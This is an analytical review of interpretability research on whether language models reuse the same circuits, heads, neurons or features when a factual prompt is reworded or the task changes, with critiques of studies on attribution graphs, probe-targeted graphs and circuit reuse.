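Unlike an IOI sentence, where the model picks a name from the prompt, a factual question asks for a word that the prompt doesn't contain. The standard example is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026, updated from a November 2025 version) starts from this prompt. Its graph has 1,182 features, and its method sorts 458 of them into eight groups called supernodes: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). The features in a "Say" supernode promote a word as output, while the others respond to words or ideas in the prompt. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through these supernodes, and the rest passes through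 unlabeled parts of the graph.

The labels suggest two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If the model works this way, we can predict how the graph should change with the prompt.

| Features for | Reworded: "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" | Dallas replaced by Houston | Dallas replaced by Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| "containing" and similar words | Change | Stay | Stay |
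| The city | Stay | Change to Houston | Change to Oakland |
| The state | Stay | Stay | Change to California |
| The idea of a capital | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| The answer | Stay | Stay | Change to Sacramento |

Rewording the question and changing the city to one in another state should affect opposite ends of the attribution graph. Features in early layers mostly respond to the words of the prompt, so a new wording should replace many of them and leave the late ones unchanged. Changing the city to Oakland should instead replace many late features and leave the early ones unchanged. We can therefore infer little about rewording from a result about replaced cities.

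The Houston prompt is the best check on the two-step account. If replacing Dallas with Houston made the Texas features disappear but left the answer as "Austin", the model would probably be going straight from city to capital on at least one of the two prompts.

### How probe prompting labels a feature

To find out what a feature does, Birardi and Paulo test it on prompts other than the one the graph explains. A language model writes four or five of these probe prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The method records where each feature is most active and then applies fixed rules to these records.

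A feature that peaks on content words is Semantic. Some Semantic features respond to a single word, such as "iPhone", and others to several related words, such as the painter Hopper's name and the title of one of his paintings. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", is a Say-X feature. The method names it after a nearby content word that it seems to promote. A Relationship feature is active across much of the prompt without a clear peak. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

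A single prompt isn't enough to tell what a feature does. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active only on the final "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts, it is far more active on the "the" in "is the capital city", and the method labels it Say (capital). Even this label may be too narrow, because the feature is also quite active on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is the name of a capital rather than the word "capital".

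Birardi and Paulo checked the labels by suppressing the features for one state's question and amplifying those for another's. With default settings, this changed the answer to the other state's capital in 31% of 2,450 cases, compared with less than 5% for random features from the same layers. When they tried several combinations of features and several strengths for each case and kept the best, the rate rose to 73%. The higher rate is partly a result of this search, but the labels clearly identify features with the right content.

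The same rules apply to every graph, which makes them easier to audit than GPT-5 mini's judgments in the method of Patel and colleagues. However, a language model writes new probe prompts for each graph, so one feature can get different names in two graphs.

### What the stability study compared

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the same features recur when the wording changes. They report that they wrote five differently worded prompts for each of 97 entities in four domains, extracted a graph for each prompt, and compared the sets of features over 1,592 pairs of entities. The last column below shows what share of the features common to two graphs belong to the same supernode in both.

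| Domain | Pairs | Jaccard similarity | Early layers | Late layers | Same supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cities | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% |
| Characters in books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% |

The similarities that Birardi and Paulo present as overlap across phrasings seem to compare different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, rather than two wordings of the question about Dallas. Fifty cities form 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs, exactly the number in the table, and the other three rows fit the same formula with 21, 14 and 12 entities. The paper's separate analysis of Dallas and Oakland supports this reading. Their graphs share 148 of 265 features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.56, and Birardi and Paulo place the pair at about the 93rd percentile for US cities.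 That fits a mean of 0.465 over pairs of cities.

So the table mostly describes the effect of replacing the entity. The higher overlap in early layers is expected, because two prompts that differ in little more than the name of a city will activate many of the same features for "capital", "state" and "of". Rewording would remove some of this shared text. At least on the two-step account, the late layers should have overlapped more than the early ones if the study had isolated rewording.

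In the study, a feature's activity followed a similar pattern across the different prompts for an entity and peaked on the same token 85–98% of the time. This is some evidence about rewording, but a feature can keep responding to the same word and still drop out of the graph because it no longer has enough influence on the answer.

In all four domains, the overlap is significantly higher than chance. For features, chance is easy to exceed because the transcoder has about 2.5 million of them, so two random sets of 200 would share only 0.016 on average. Graphs from another task, such as naming a painter, would again be a stricter baseline.

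The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features. Of these, 119 are in the same supernode in both graphs and carry about half the influence in each. Another 25 change their label to match the new city, including 15 that move from Say (Austin) to Say (Sacramento).

These fifteen features matter for the question of reuse because a feature that promotes both capitals could hardly determine which one the model outputs. It may promote state capitals in general, in which case the label "Say (Austin)" is too specific. The choice of Austin must then come largely from elsewhere, perhaps from the 55 features that appear only in the Dallas graph and carry 22% of its influence. Whether the fifteen features keep their role depends on whether we describe that role as naming Austin or as naming the capital.

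Across all pairs of US cities, 77% of shared features stay in the same supernode, 16% change their label appropriately, and 7% end up in unrelated supernodes. For characters in books, 40% end up in unrelated supernodes. Birardi and Paulo attribute this higher figure to the difficulty of matching literary names automatically, so it probably overstates how many features change their role.

There is much less evidence here than for IOI. Franco and colleagues varied wording and name order separately in three models, so they could distinguish the two effects. The stability study uses one model and one transcoder, and its graphs don't show why heads attend where they do. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding experiment for the Dallas question. Five wordings and ten cities, two from each of five states, would be enough, and would give 50 graphs. These contain 100 pairs with the same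 city and different wordings, and 225 pairs with the same wording and different cities, of which 25 also share the state. If the two-step account is right, the state and answer features should recur in the same-city pairs and the 25 same-state pairs, but not in the other 200.

### Graphs that explain a concept

Rewording a prompt can also change the model's next word without changing its internal classification of the text. For instance, a model may internally classify a quoted message as toxic and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". An ordinary attribution graph shows how the model produced "removed", but not how it classified the message. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore build graphs that explain the classification.

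They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the residual stream. (It has nothing to do with the probe prompts above.) To find the direction θ for toxicity, they subtract the average activation on harmless texts from the average on toxic ones. The score for a new text with residual stream x is

S = θ · x

and the graph traces which features raise S, where an ordinary attribution graph would trace the logit of a token. Palit and colleagues call this concept-targeted attribution. They made graphs for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning, with 100 prompts for each concept. The prompts are different texts, such as 100 film reviews, and not rewordings of one text. This makes recurrence harder to achieve, but also harder to interpret, because the texts share a genre as well as a concept.

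In Gemma-2-2B, the graphs for one concept differed considerably from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This effect was strongest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning, and for truthfulness it depended on the layer. Palit and colleagues conclude that the graphs vary around a "canonical mechanistic core".

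How they chose the features explains part of this result. They took 100 strongly active features, recorded whether each was present in each prompt's graph, and used ridge regression to predict how far the probe's score was from its decision threshold. Ridge regression shrinks every estimated effect toward zero, and it shrinks the effects of rare features most. If only one feature were in the regression, and it were present in a share p of n prompts, its effect would be multiplied by

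n·p(1 − p) / (n·p(1 − p) + α)

Palit and colleagues used 100 prompts and a penalty of α = 10, so a feature present in half the prompts keeps 71% of its effect, while one present in only two keeps 16%. The top predictors will therefore tend to be common features, whatever mechanism the model uses, whereas a random feature is usually rare. They also appear to have counted recurrence in the same 100 prompts they used to choose the predictors.

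The regression also gives no weight to a feature that is present in every prompt, because p(1 − p) is then zero. So the procedure favors common features but would miss a core that never varied.

For sentiment, the recurring features explain little of how the model tells praise from criticism. The most informative feature is present in 87 of the 100 graphs, but it is about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably responds to film reviews in general rather than to their sentiment. The same feature is one of the two main predictors of toxicity, where Palit and colleagues describe it as a detector of expletives and slurs. At the layer where they found the recurring core for sentiment, the regression explained only 8% of the variance in the probe's scores.

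The evidence for reuse is stronger for toxicity. Two first-layer features are each present in about half the prompts, and the predicted score changes sign when they are missing. One responds to insults about intelligence, and Palit and colleagues associate the other with expletives and slurs. The predictions correlate well with the actual scores at every layer. This is good evidence that the model reuses a few word detectors to recognize toxic text. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, since a threat in polite language might activate neither detector.

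Palit and colleagues also ablated the roughly 190 features that were in the toxicity graph but not in the ordinary graph for the next token. The average score fell from 103 to 41, and the next token never changed. The graphs therefore contain features that matter for the concept. But the experiment removed all these features together, so it doesn't show whether the recurring ones affect the score more than the ones that vary. One could test this by choosing features that predict the score on half the prompts, ablating them on the other half, and comparing the effect with that of ablating equally common features that don't predict the score.

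### Which heads stay when the wording changes

Studies of attention heads and MLP blocks have tried more kinds of wording than studies of attribution graphs, but most of the head and MLP studies average over prompts. Many groups have retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but no circuit for factual recall has been retested as widely.

One early study, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), changed the order of the key words in prompts that ask for a country's capital. The main heads, including 9.8 and 10.0, stayed important, while some others, such as 11.2 and 7.8, became more influential. This resembles the DoubleIO result, where the original heads remained and the circuit gained some edges.

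In factual recall, however, shared heads can be misleading. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found "subject heads" that retrieve facts about a person or thing even when those facts don't answer the prompt. It also found "relation heads" that attend to a phrase such as "plays the sport of" and retrieve many possible answers of that type. A prompt about an athlete's sport and one about the same athlete's country could therefore share subject heads. When someone rewords a question about the same athlete, the relation heads are the ones to compare.

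Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the largest change of wording in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, comparing instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for attention heads whose output, translated into vocabulary items, describes the task. For the capital-city task, head 16.25 produces words like "cities" on both kinds of prompt. When the prompt asks who makes a product, it produces words like "companies". Across 17 tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of these heads.

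The criterion is lenient because a head qualifies if a single task word is among its top ten vocabulary items on at least 10% of the prompts. A head could therefore be active on most instructions but few lists and still count as shared. But Yang and colleagues also tested what the heads do by averaging their outputs over prompts of one kind, scaling them up, and patching them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from lists had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, had much less effect. Depending on the task, the patch restored between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

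This is the best evidence that a factual task keeps part of its mechanism when the wording changes drastically. Another group of heads that represent the task, called function-vector heads, mostly differs between instructions and examples, so researchers who examined only those heads would have concluded the opposite.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier work on prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training. In one example, the word "Redefine" comes before a false sentence giving Australia's official language as Indonesian, and the sentence is then repeated without its last word, which the model can fill in with the true answer or the false one. The earlier paper, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), had used capital cities to find attention heads that favor the answer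 learned in training and heads that favor the one in the prompt. In the replication, the important heads in GPT-2 kept favoring the same kind of answer when "Redefine" became "Repeat" or "This is true".

The size of the effect depended much more on sentence structure. With the original wording in both sentences, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the false statement began "Consider Australia. It …" and the second sentence kept the original wording, the number rose to 2,186. When both sentences began "Many people know", it fell to 10. Multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the number from 412 to 5,032, from 2,186 to 7,651, and from 10 to 2,990. These heads therefore have the same kind of effect under each wording, even though the unmodified model gives the true answer at very different rates.

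But these heads turned out to suppress copying in general, not to recall facts. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with a true one, strengthening the heads made the model less likely to repeat it. Strengthening them therefore helps the true answer only when the prompt contains a false one. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could get it from the name without recalling the fact. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. So a set of heads can be stable under rewording even when researchers are wrong about what it does.

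None of these studies found that a new wording moved recall to an entirely different set of heads or layers. The kind of fact seems to matter more than the wording. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, head 24.5 favored the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect across the dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a circuit based on the average would probably leave it out. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) likewise reports that different heads are critical for naming the language of a book and for classifying an animal.

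The location of recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it in early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL and the Llama models, but in early attention layers in Qwen models. If both the template and the model change, a different result may therefore come from the model rather than the template.

*Paths Not Taken* also covers translation. Ablating the five most important English heads for a kind of fact sharply lowered accuracy on non-English questions that the model had answered correctly, so those answers relied on the English heads. The ablation had little effect on questions the model had got wrong, but this is weak evidence on its own because accuracy on them could hardly fall. Adding examples in the other language made the English heads active again, which suggests that the model had underused them. Studies that keep only correct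 answers, as Yang and colleagues did when measuring overlap, may therefore overestimate how often a new wording leads to the same heads.

### The same answer from memory or from a cue

Even correct answers may come from different mechanisms. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling the fact or relying on the Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 prompts that earlier work had treated as examples of recall because GPT-2 XL answered them correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on such cues for 510 of them. They also found 365 prompts about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the answer.

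They then built separate datasets for exact recall, cues and guesses. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as a guess otherwise. They isolated cues by using invented people, about whom the model has no facts to recall. For the recall dataset, they kept correct, confident answers about well-known subjects and removed any that a cue could explain.

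Corrupting the subject and then restoring one state at a time showed that exact recall depended on MLP blocks in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. Predictions based on cues or guesses depended more on late MLP blocks at the last token. An average over a dataset that mixes these cases may describe none of them well.

One wording of a question could lead the model to use the remembered fact, while another could lead it to rely on the name. The graphs would then differ because the mechanisms differ, even though the answer was "Sweden" both times. Saynova and colleagues compared groups of different questions, so they haven't shown that a single fact switches in this way. Their recall group also contains only answers that stay the same across several paraphrases, so it is poorly suited to finding such a switch. A more direct test would put an invented Swedish-sounding name into both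 wordings. If the model answered "Sweden" to only one of them, a name cue would be a likely source of the difference between the original graphs.

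## How the size of the unit decides the answer

Studies of attention heads in factual recall mostly found that the model used the same heads when a prompt was reworded, but attribution graphs for closely related questions shared less than half of their features. The prompts and models also differed, but the size of the unit alone could produce this contrast. Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B computes its output from 9,216 neurons, each of which is a single number. If one prompt depends on a hundred of these neurons and another depends on a different hundred, the two prompts share a node if the nodes are whole blocks, but none if the nodes are neurons.

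Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits built from components with circuits built from neurons on the same tasks and models. They measured consistency, meaning that the same units recur across examples of one task, and specificity, meaning that a task's circuit differs from those of other tasks. The component circuits were consistent but not specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether a model appears to reuse a mechanism.

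### How often the same units recur

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object described in the prompt (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. For each of 1,000 training examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every node in the model and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with components as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

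The task circuit S_P is the set of nodes that appear in at least a share P of these single-example circuits. Reuse@P is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where n is the number of examples and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i.

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, f, g} and {a, c, h, i}. Only a, b and c appear in at least half of them, so they form the three-node task circuit at P = 50%. This task circuit covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the other two, which gives a Reuse@50 of 0.625. At P = 100%, only a remains, and Reuse@100 is 0.25.

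When Li and Subramani used components as nodes, the median Reuse@50 across models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG scoring and 78.4% with relevance patching (RelP). When they used neurons, the medians were 3.9% and 4.5%. Circuits made of random nodes would score zero at either size, because each node would appear in about 10% of the circuits and none would reach 50%. The few recurring neurons therefore reflect something about the task, but they make up very little of each example's circuit.

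The high figure for components is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks, at least for Gemma. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit contains 24 nodes. On addition prompts, EAP-IG selected MLP blocks for an average of 23.7 of the 24 nodes. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so once MLP blocks outrank heads, reuse above 90% follows almost automatically. Measured reuse also depends on the threshold. Across all models, mean reuse under EAP-IG fell to 38.5% when a component had to appear in all 1,000 circuits.

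The low figure for neurons might partly result from keeping too many of them in each circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully reproduce its behavior on subject-verb agreement, and that circuits of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of features. If a few hundred neurons are enough, a circuit containing 10% of all neurons consists mostly of marginal ones, which can easily vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, and neurons still recurred much less than components did. But even their smallest circuits, the top 1%, contained more than 2,000 neurons, so their results don't rule out a small core of neurons that stays the same across prompts.

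Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG to ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse@95 for components was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main training run. For most of that run, the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors was near chance. The early circuits were therefore the most consistent, even though on those three tasks there was hardly any successful behavior for them to explain. In the last stage of training, CopyColors accuracy rose from 38% to 98% and reuse on that task rose to about 30%, while reuse on IOI fell to 7%.

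### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A recurring node may still be irrelevant to the answer, so Li and Subramani ablated each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Because removing any large set of nodes weakens a model, they also measured accuracy after ablating a random control set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. The necessity of a circuit is the difference between the two accuracies, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. If a model scores 90% intact, 72% without the control set and 27% without the circuit, necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5.

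Some component circuits can't be compared with an exactly matched control. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a control drawn from outside it can include only attention heads. This probably makes the circuit look more necessary than a fair comparison would. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because all their nodes are of one kind.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit. The gap is near zero if ablating other tasks' circuits reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as ablating the task's own.

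| Nodes | Scoring method | Median Reuse@50 | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuit for science questions therefore matters about as much for addition as addition's own component circuit does. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points; in the other three models it is close to zero. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros had little effect on these results.

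Some of these circuits are so large that removing them could break the model, and a set containing every MLP block is unlikely to be specific to addition. But Li and Subramani also tested smaller sets, using only components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits for a task. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both from those exclusive to one. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing components exclusive to one task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Removing the components exclusive to addition cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. So task-specific components exist, but they are the exception in this set of tasks.

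Neuron circuits have an exception too, since ablating the one for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. These circuits contain no attention heads, and GPT-2 small solves IOI mainly with heads, so the neurons that recur may not be the parts that choose the name.

All five models have at most 4 billion parameters, but neurons are also specific in much larger ones. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. Replacing the activity of one task's neurons with their activity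 on an altered problem lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues found one set of neurons per task, so they did not test whether the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

Measured overlap also depends on whether nodes or edges are compared. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extracted EAP-IG circuits for ten tasks in five models, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and compared their edges. The median Jaccard similarity between two tasks was 0.11. Li and Subramani compared nodes using the same scoring method and got an average of 0.56. The two studies used different tasks and models, and unequal circuit sizes lower the first figure. For example, the subject-verb circuit has 0.71% of a model's edges on average and the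 circuit for naming an object's color has 3.00%, so their similarity could hardly exceed 0.24. Still, two tasks can easily use the same few dozen components but mostly different edges between them.

### Features behave like neurons

Features might be reused across prompts, because researchers train them to capture single concepts, and a concept should recur whenever the task requires it. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B, using public sparse autoencoders that split the residual stream after each layer into about 16,000 features. They scored only the features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the highest-scoring 10% of these formed each example's circuit.

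Average Reuse@50 was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, compared with 91–100% for components. Most of the features' advantage over neurons came from addition, where they scored 41% and neurons scored 4%. Features were about as specific as neurons, with average gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's original accuracy, respectively. Their task circuits were smaller, averaging 226 nodes compared with 2,242 for neurons. Features from larger autoencoders, which had about 65,000 features per layer, did not recur more on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

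The IOI results suggest why features recur so rarely. There, 256 features appeared in at least half of the circuits, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top 10% of features for each individual example reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

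The model may still use one mechanism for all the names, because a single procedure that copies whichever name occurs once would also involve different features for "Mary" and "Tiffany", just as the Dallas and Oakland questions involve Texas and California. Grouping features into supernodes might recover some of the missing consistency, but Li and Subramani counted features individually. Their features also came from the residual stream of one model, and nobody seems to have calculated Reuse@P for attribution graphs built with transcoders.

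### Two scoring methods, two circuits

RelP computes the slope of the task score once, whereas EAP-IG averages it over several points. RelP does this in a simplified version of the model that holds fixed the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron's response. This simplification makes the attribution add up correctly from layer to layer, and RelP needs one backward pass where EAP-IG needed five.

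Both methods show the same contrast between components and neurons, but they find different circuits. For the same task in the same model, their component circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, and their neuron circuits 0.16. Under EAP-IG alone, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Low overlap between an EAP-IG circuit for a question and a RelP circuit for a paraphrase of it would not be evidence that the model handles the two wordings differently.

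Some of the disagreement is about how much MLP blocks matter. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks, whereas RelP circuits for IOI in these models are mostly heads. It isn't clear which method to trust. Arora and colleagues found that RelP gave smaller and more faithful circuits than a close relative of EAP-IG. But in Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating EAP-IG component circuits did much more damage relative to the control, though the difficulty of matching MLP blocks may have exaggerated this.

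### Earlier claims of reuse, reread

The best-known evidence that language models reuse circuits predates these tests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what color the pencil is. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same for both tasks. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. The repeated word is a name to avoid in IOI and the object whose color the model needs in Colored Objects.

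According to Li and Subramani, studies like this one cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues partially checked for this in an appendix by tracing two less similar tasks, completing a year with a later one and naming a country's capital. Only 17% of the year circuit also appeared in the IOI circuit and 22% in the Colored Objects circuit, and 25% of the capital circuit appeared in both. These overlaps are much lower than 78%, which suggests that the 78% reflects real similarity.

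But the comparison is uneven because the IOI and Colored Objects circuits consist only of heads, while about half the nodes in the other two are MLP blocks, which could not have matched anything. Among heads alone, the overlap is three or four out of nine for the year task and four out of seven for capitals, or between 33% and 57%. The 78% is still higher, but by a much smaller margin, and the baseline is calculated from only a handful of heads.

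Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the attention heads, which gives better evidence of reuse than overlap does. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, and the S-inhibition heads from IOI were active but spread their attention over all the colors. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative name mover to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The name movers also attended less to the wrong colors, as the IOI account predicts. General-purpose parts that merely keep the model running would probably not respond this way.

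The overlap was smaller in larger models. Of the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads copied or suppressed words on both tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly found limited overlap among the top heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks, even though the tasks went through the same broad stages. In such cases, a count of shared parts would understate how similar the algorithms are.

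Two later studies also reported shared circuits for related tasks. Li and Subramani write that Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a common subcircuit for continuing different kinds of sequence, and that Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar operations on strings of text. A common algorithm is plausible for sequence tasks because they resemble one another, but shared components alone can't establish it, since component circuits for addition and science questions also overlap heavily.

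### General-purpose parts and the right comparison

Li and Subramani challenge their own framing by suggesting that circuits may fail to be specific because models really do reuse general-purpose parts. A model that can look things up in a prompt doesn't need to learn this separately for names, digits and colors, and such reuse may help it handle new tasks. The shared parts would then be worth studying for their own sake.

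Llama-3.2-3B provides some evidence for this, since 17 of its components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani did not investigate, and three are attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which usually means a head is idle. Another, head 15.18, gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. It appears to pick out whatever the task operates on, which would be reuse in the ordinary sense.

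However, this kind of reuse is little help in predicting behavior. If head 15.18 is active on a tested prompt and on a new one, damaging it would probably affect both. But it is also active on prompts where the model does something quite different, so we can't tell from its presence which test results carry over to the new prompt. A shared head also doesn't always do the same work, as the opposed signals to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small showed. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) switched the task inside two larger models by editing early activations, and the same heads then responded to a different fact in an unchanged prompt.

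Han and colleagues found a 3.0% overlap even between tasks from different domains, which is dozens of times what random sets of neurons would share. The overlap between two prompts should therefore count as evidence of a common mechanism only to the extent that it exceeds their overlap with unrelated prompts.

Comparing a pair of tasks with other pairs also removes some of the conflict between units. The two ARC tasks come from the same benchmark, so they should use similar mechanisms. Depending on the model, their Jaccard similarity is 0.76 to 0.96 for component circuits and 0.35 to 0.56 for neuron circuits. Taken alone, the component scores suggest one mechanism, while the neuron scores suggest two that partly overlap. But the average pair of tasks scores 0.56 with components under EAP-IG, and no other pair exceeds 0.19 with neurons. The ARC tasks are therefore unusually similar by either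 unit, and more clearly so with neurons.

Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and ARC have a similarity of 0.46 to 0.86, and Li and Subramani point out that both tasks use a multiple-choice format. Someone comparing two multiple-choice wordings of a chemistry question should therefore include multiple-choice questions on other subjects in the baseline of unrelated prompts.

The search for a circuit can also include the comparison. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC on texts that call for a skill, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and on altered versions that don't, then kept only the paths that appeared for the original texts and not for the altered ones. Without these paths, the circuit almost never gave GPT-2 small's original next word, while deleting a similar number of random paths did much less harm. But this subtraction discards general-purpose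 parts, even those the skill depends on, so the remaining paths are only the distinctive part of a mechanism and can't run alone.

In a Gemma 2 model, the EAP-IG component circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical. Two wordings of the same question cannot overlap more than these two different tasks do, so even a good baseline leaves no difference to measure. A researcher working with this model would have to use a smaller unit.

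## Causal tests of whether different graphs do the same work

Two different tasks can have identical component circuits, and one task in one model can yield two circuits that share very few edges. To find out whether such circuits perform the same function, researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts, or move internal states between prompts, and check the model's answers.

### Why several circuits can each be enough

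Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 candidate explanations. Many of the 85 circuits are probably near-duplicates, because adding a harmless edge to a working circuit produces another one.

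The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer parts were left unused. A language model performs many tasks with the same parts, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than these networks did. But a larger network doesn't necessarily have fewer valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 in just the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

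Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches for alternatives by learning which edges to keep and penalizing edges that an earlier circuit used. On IOI in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty such circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, had only 11 edges common to all of them.

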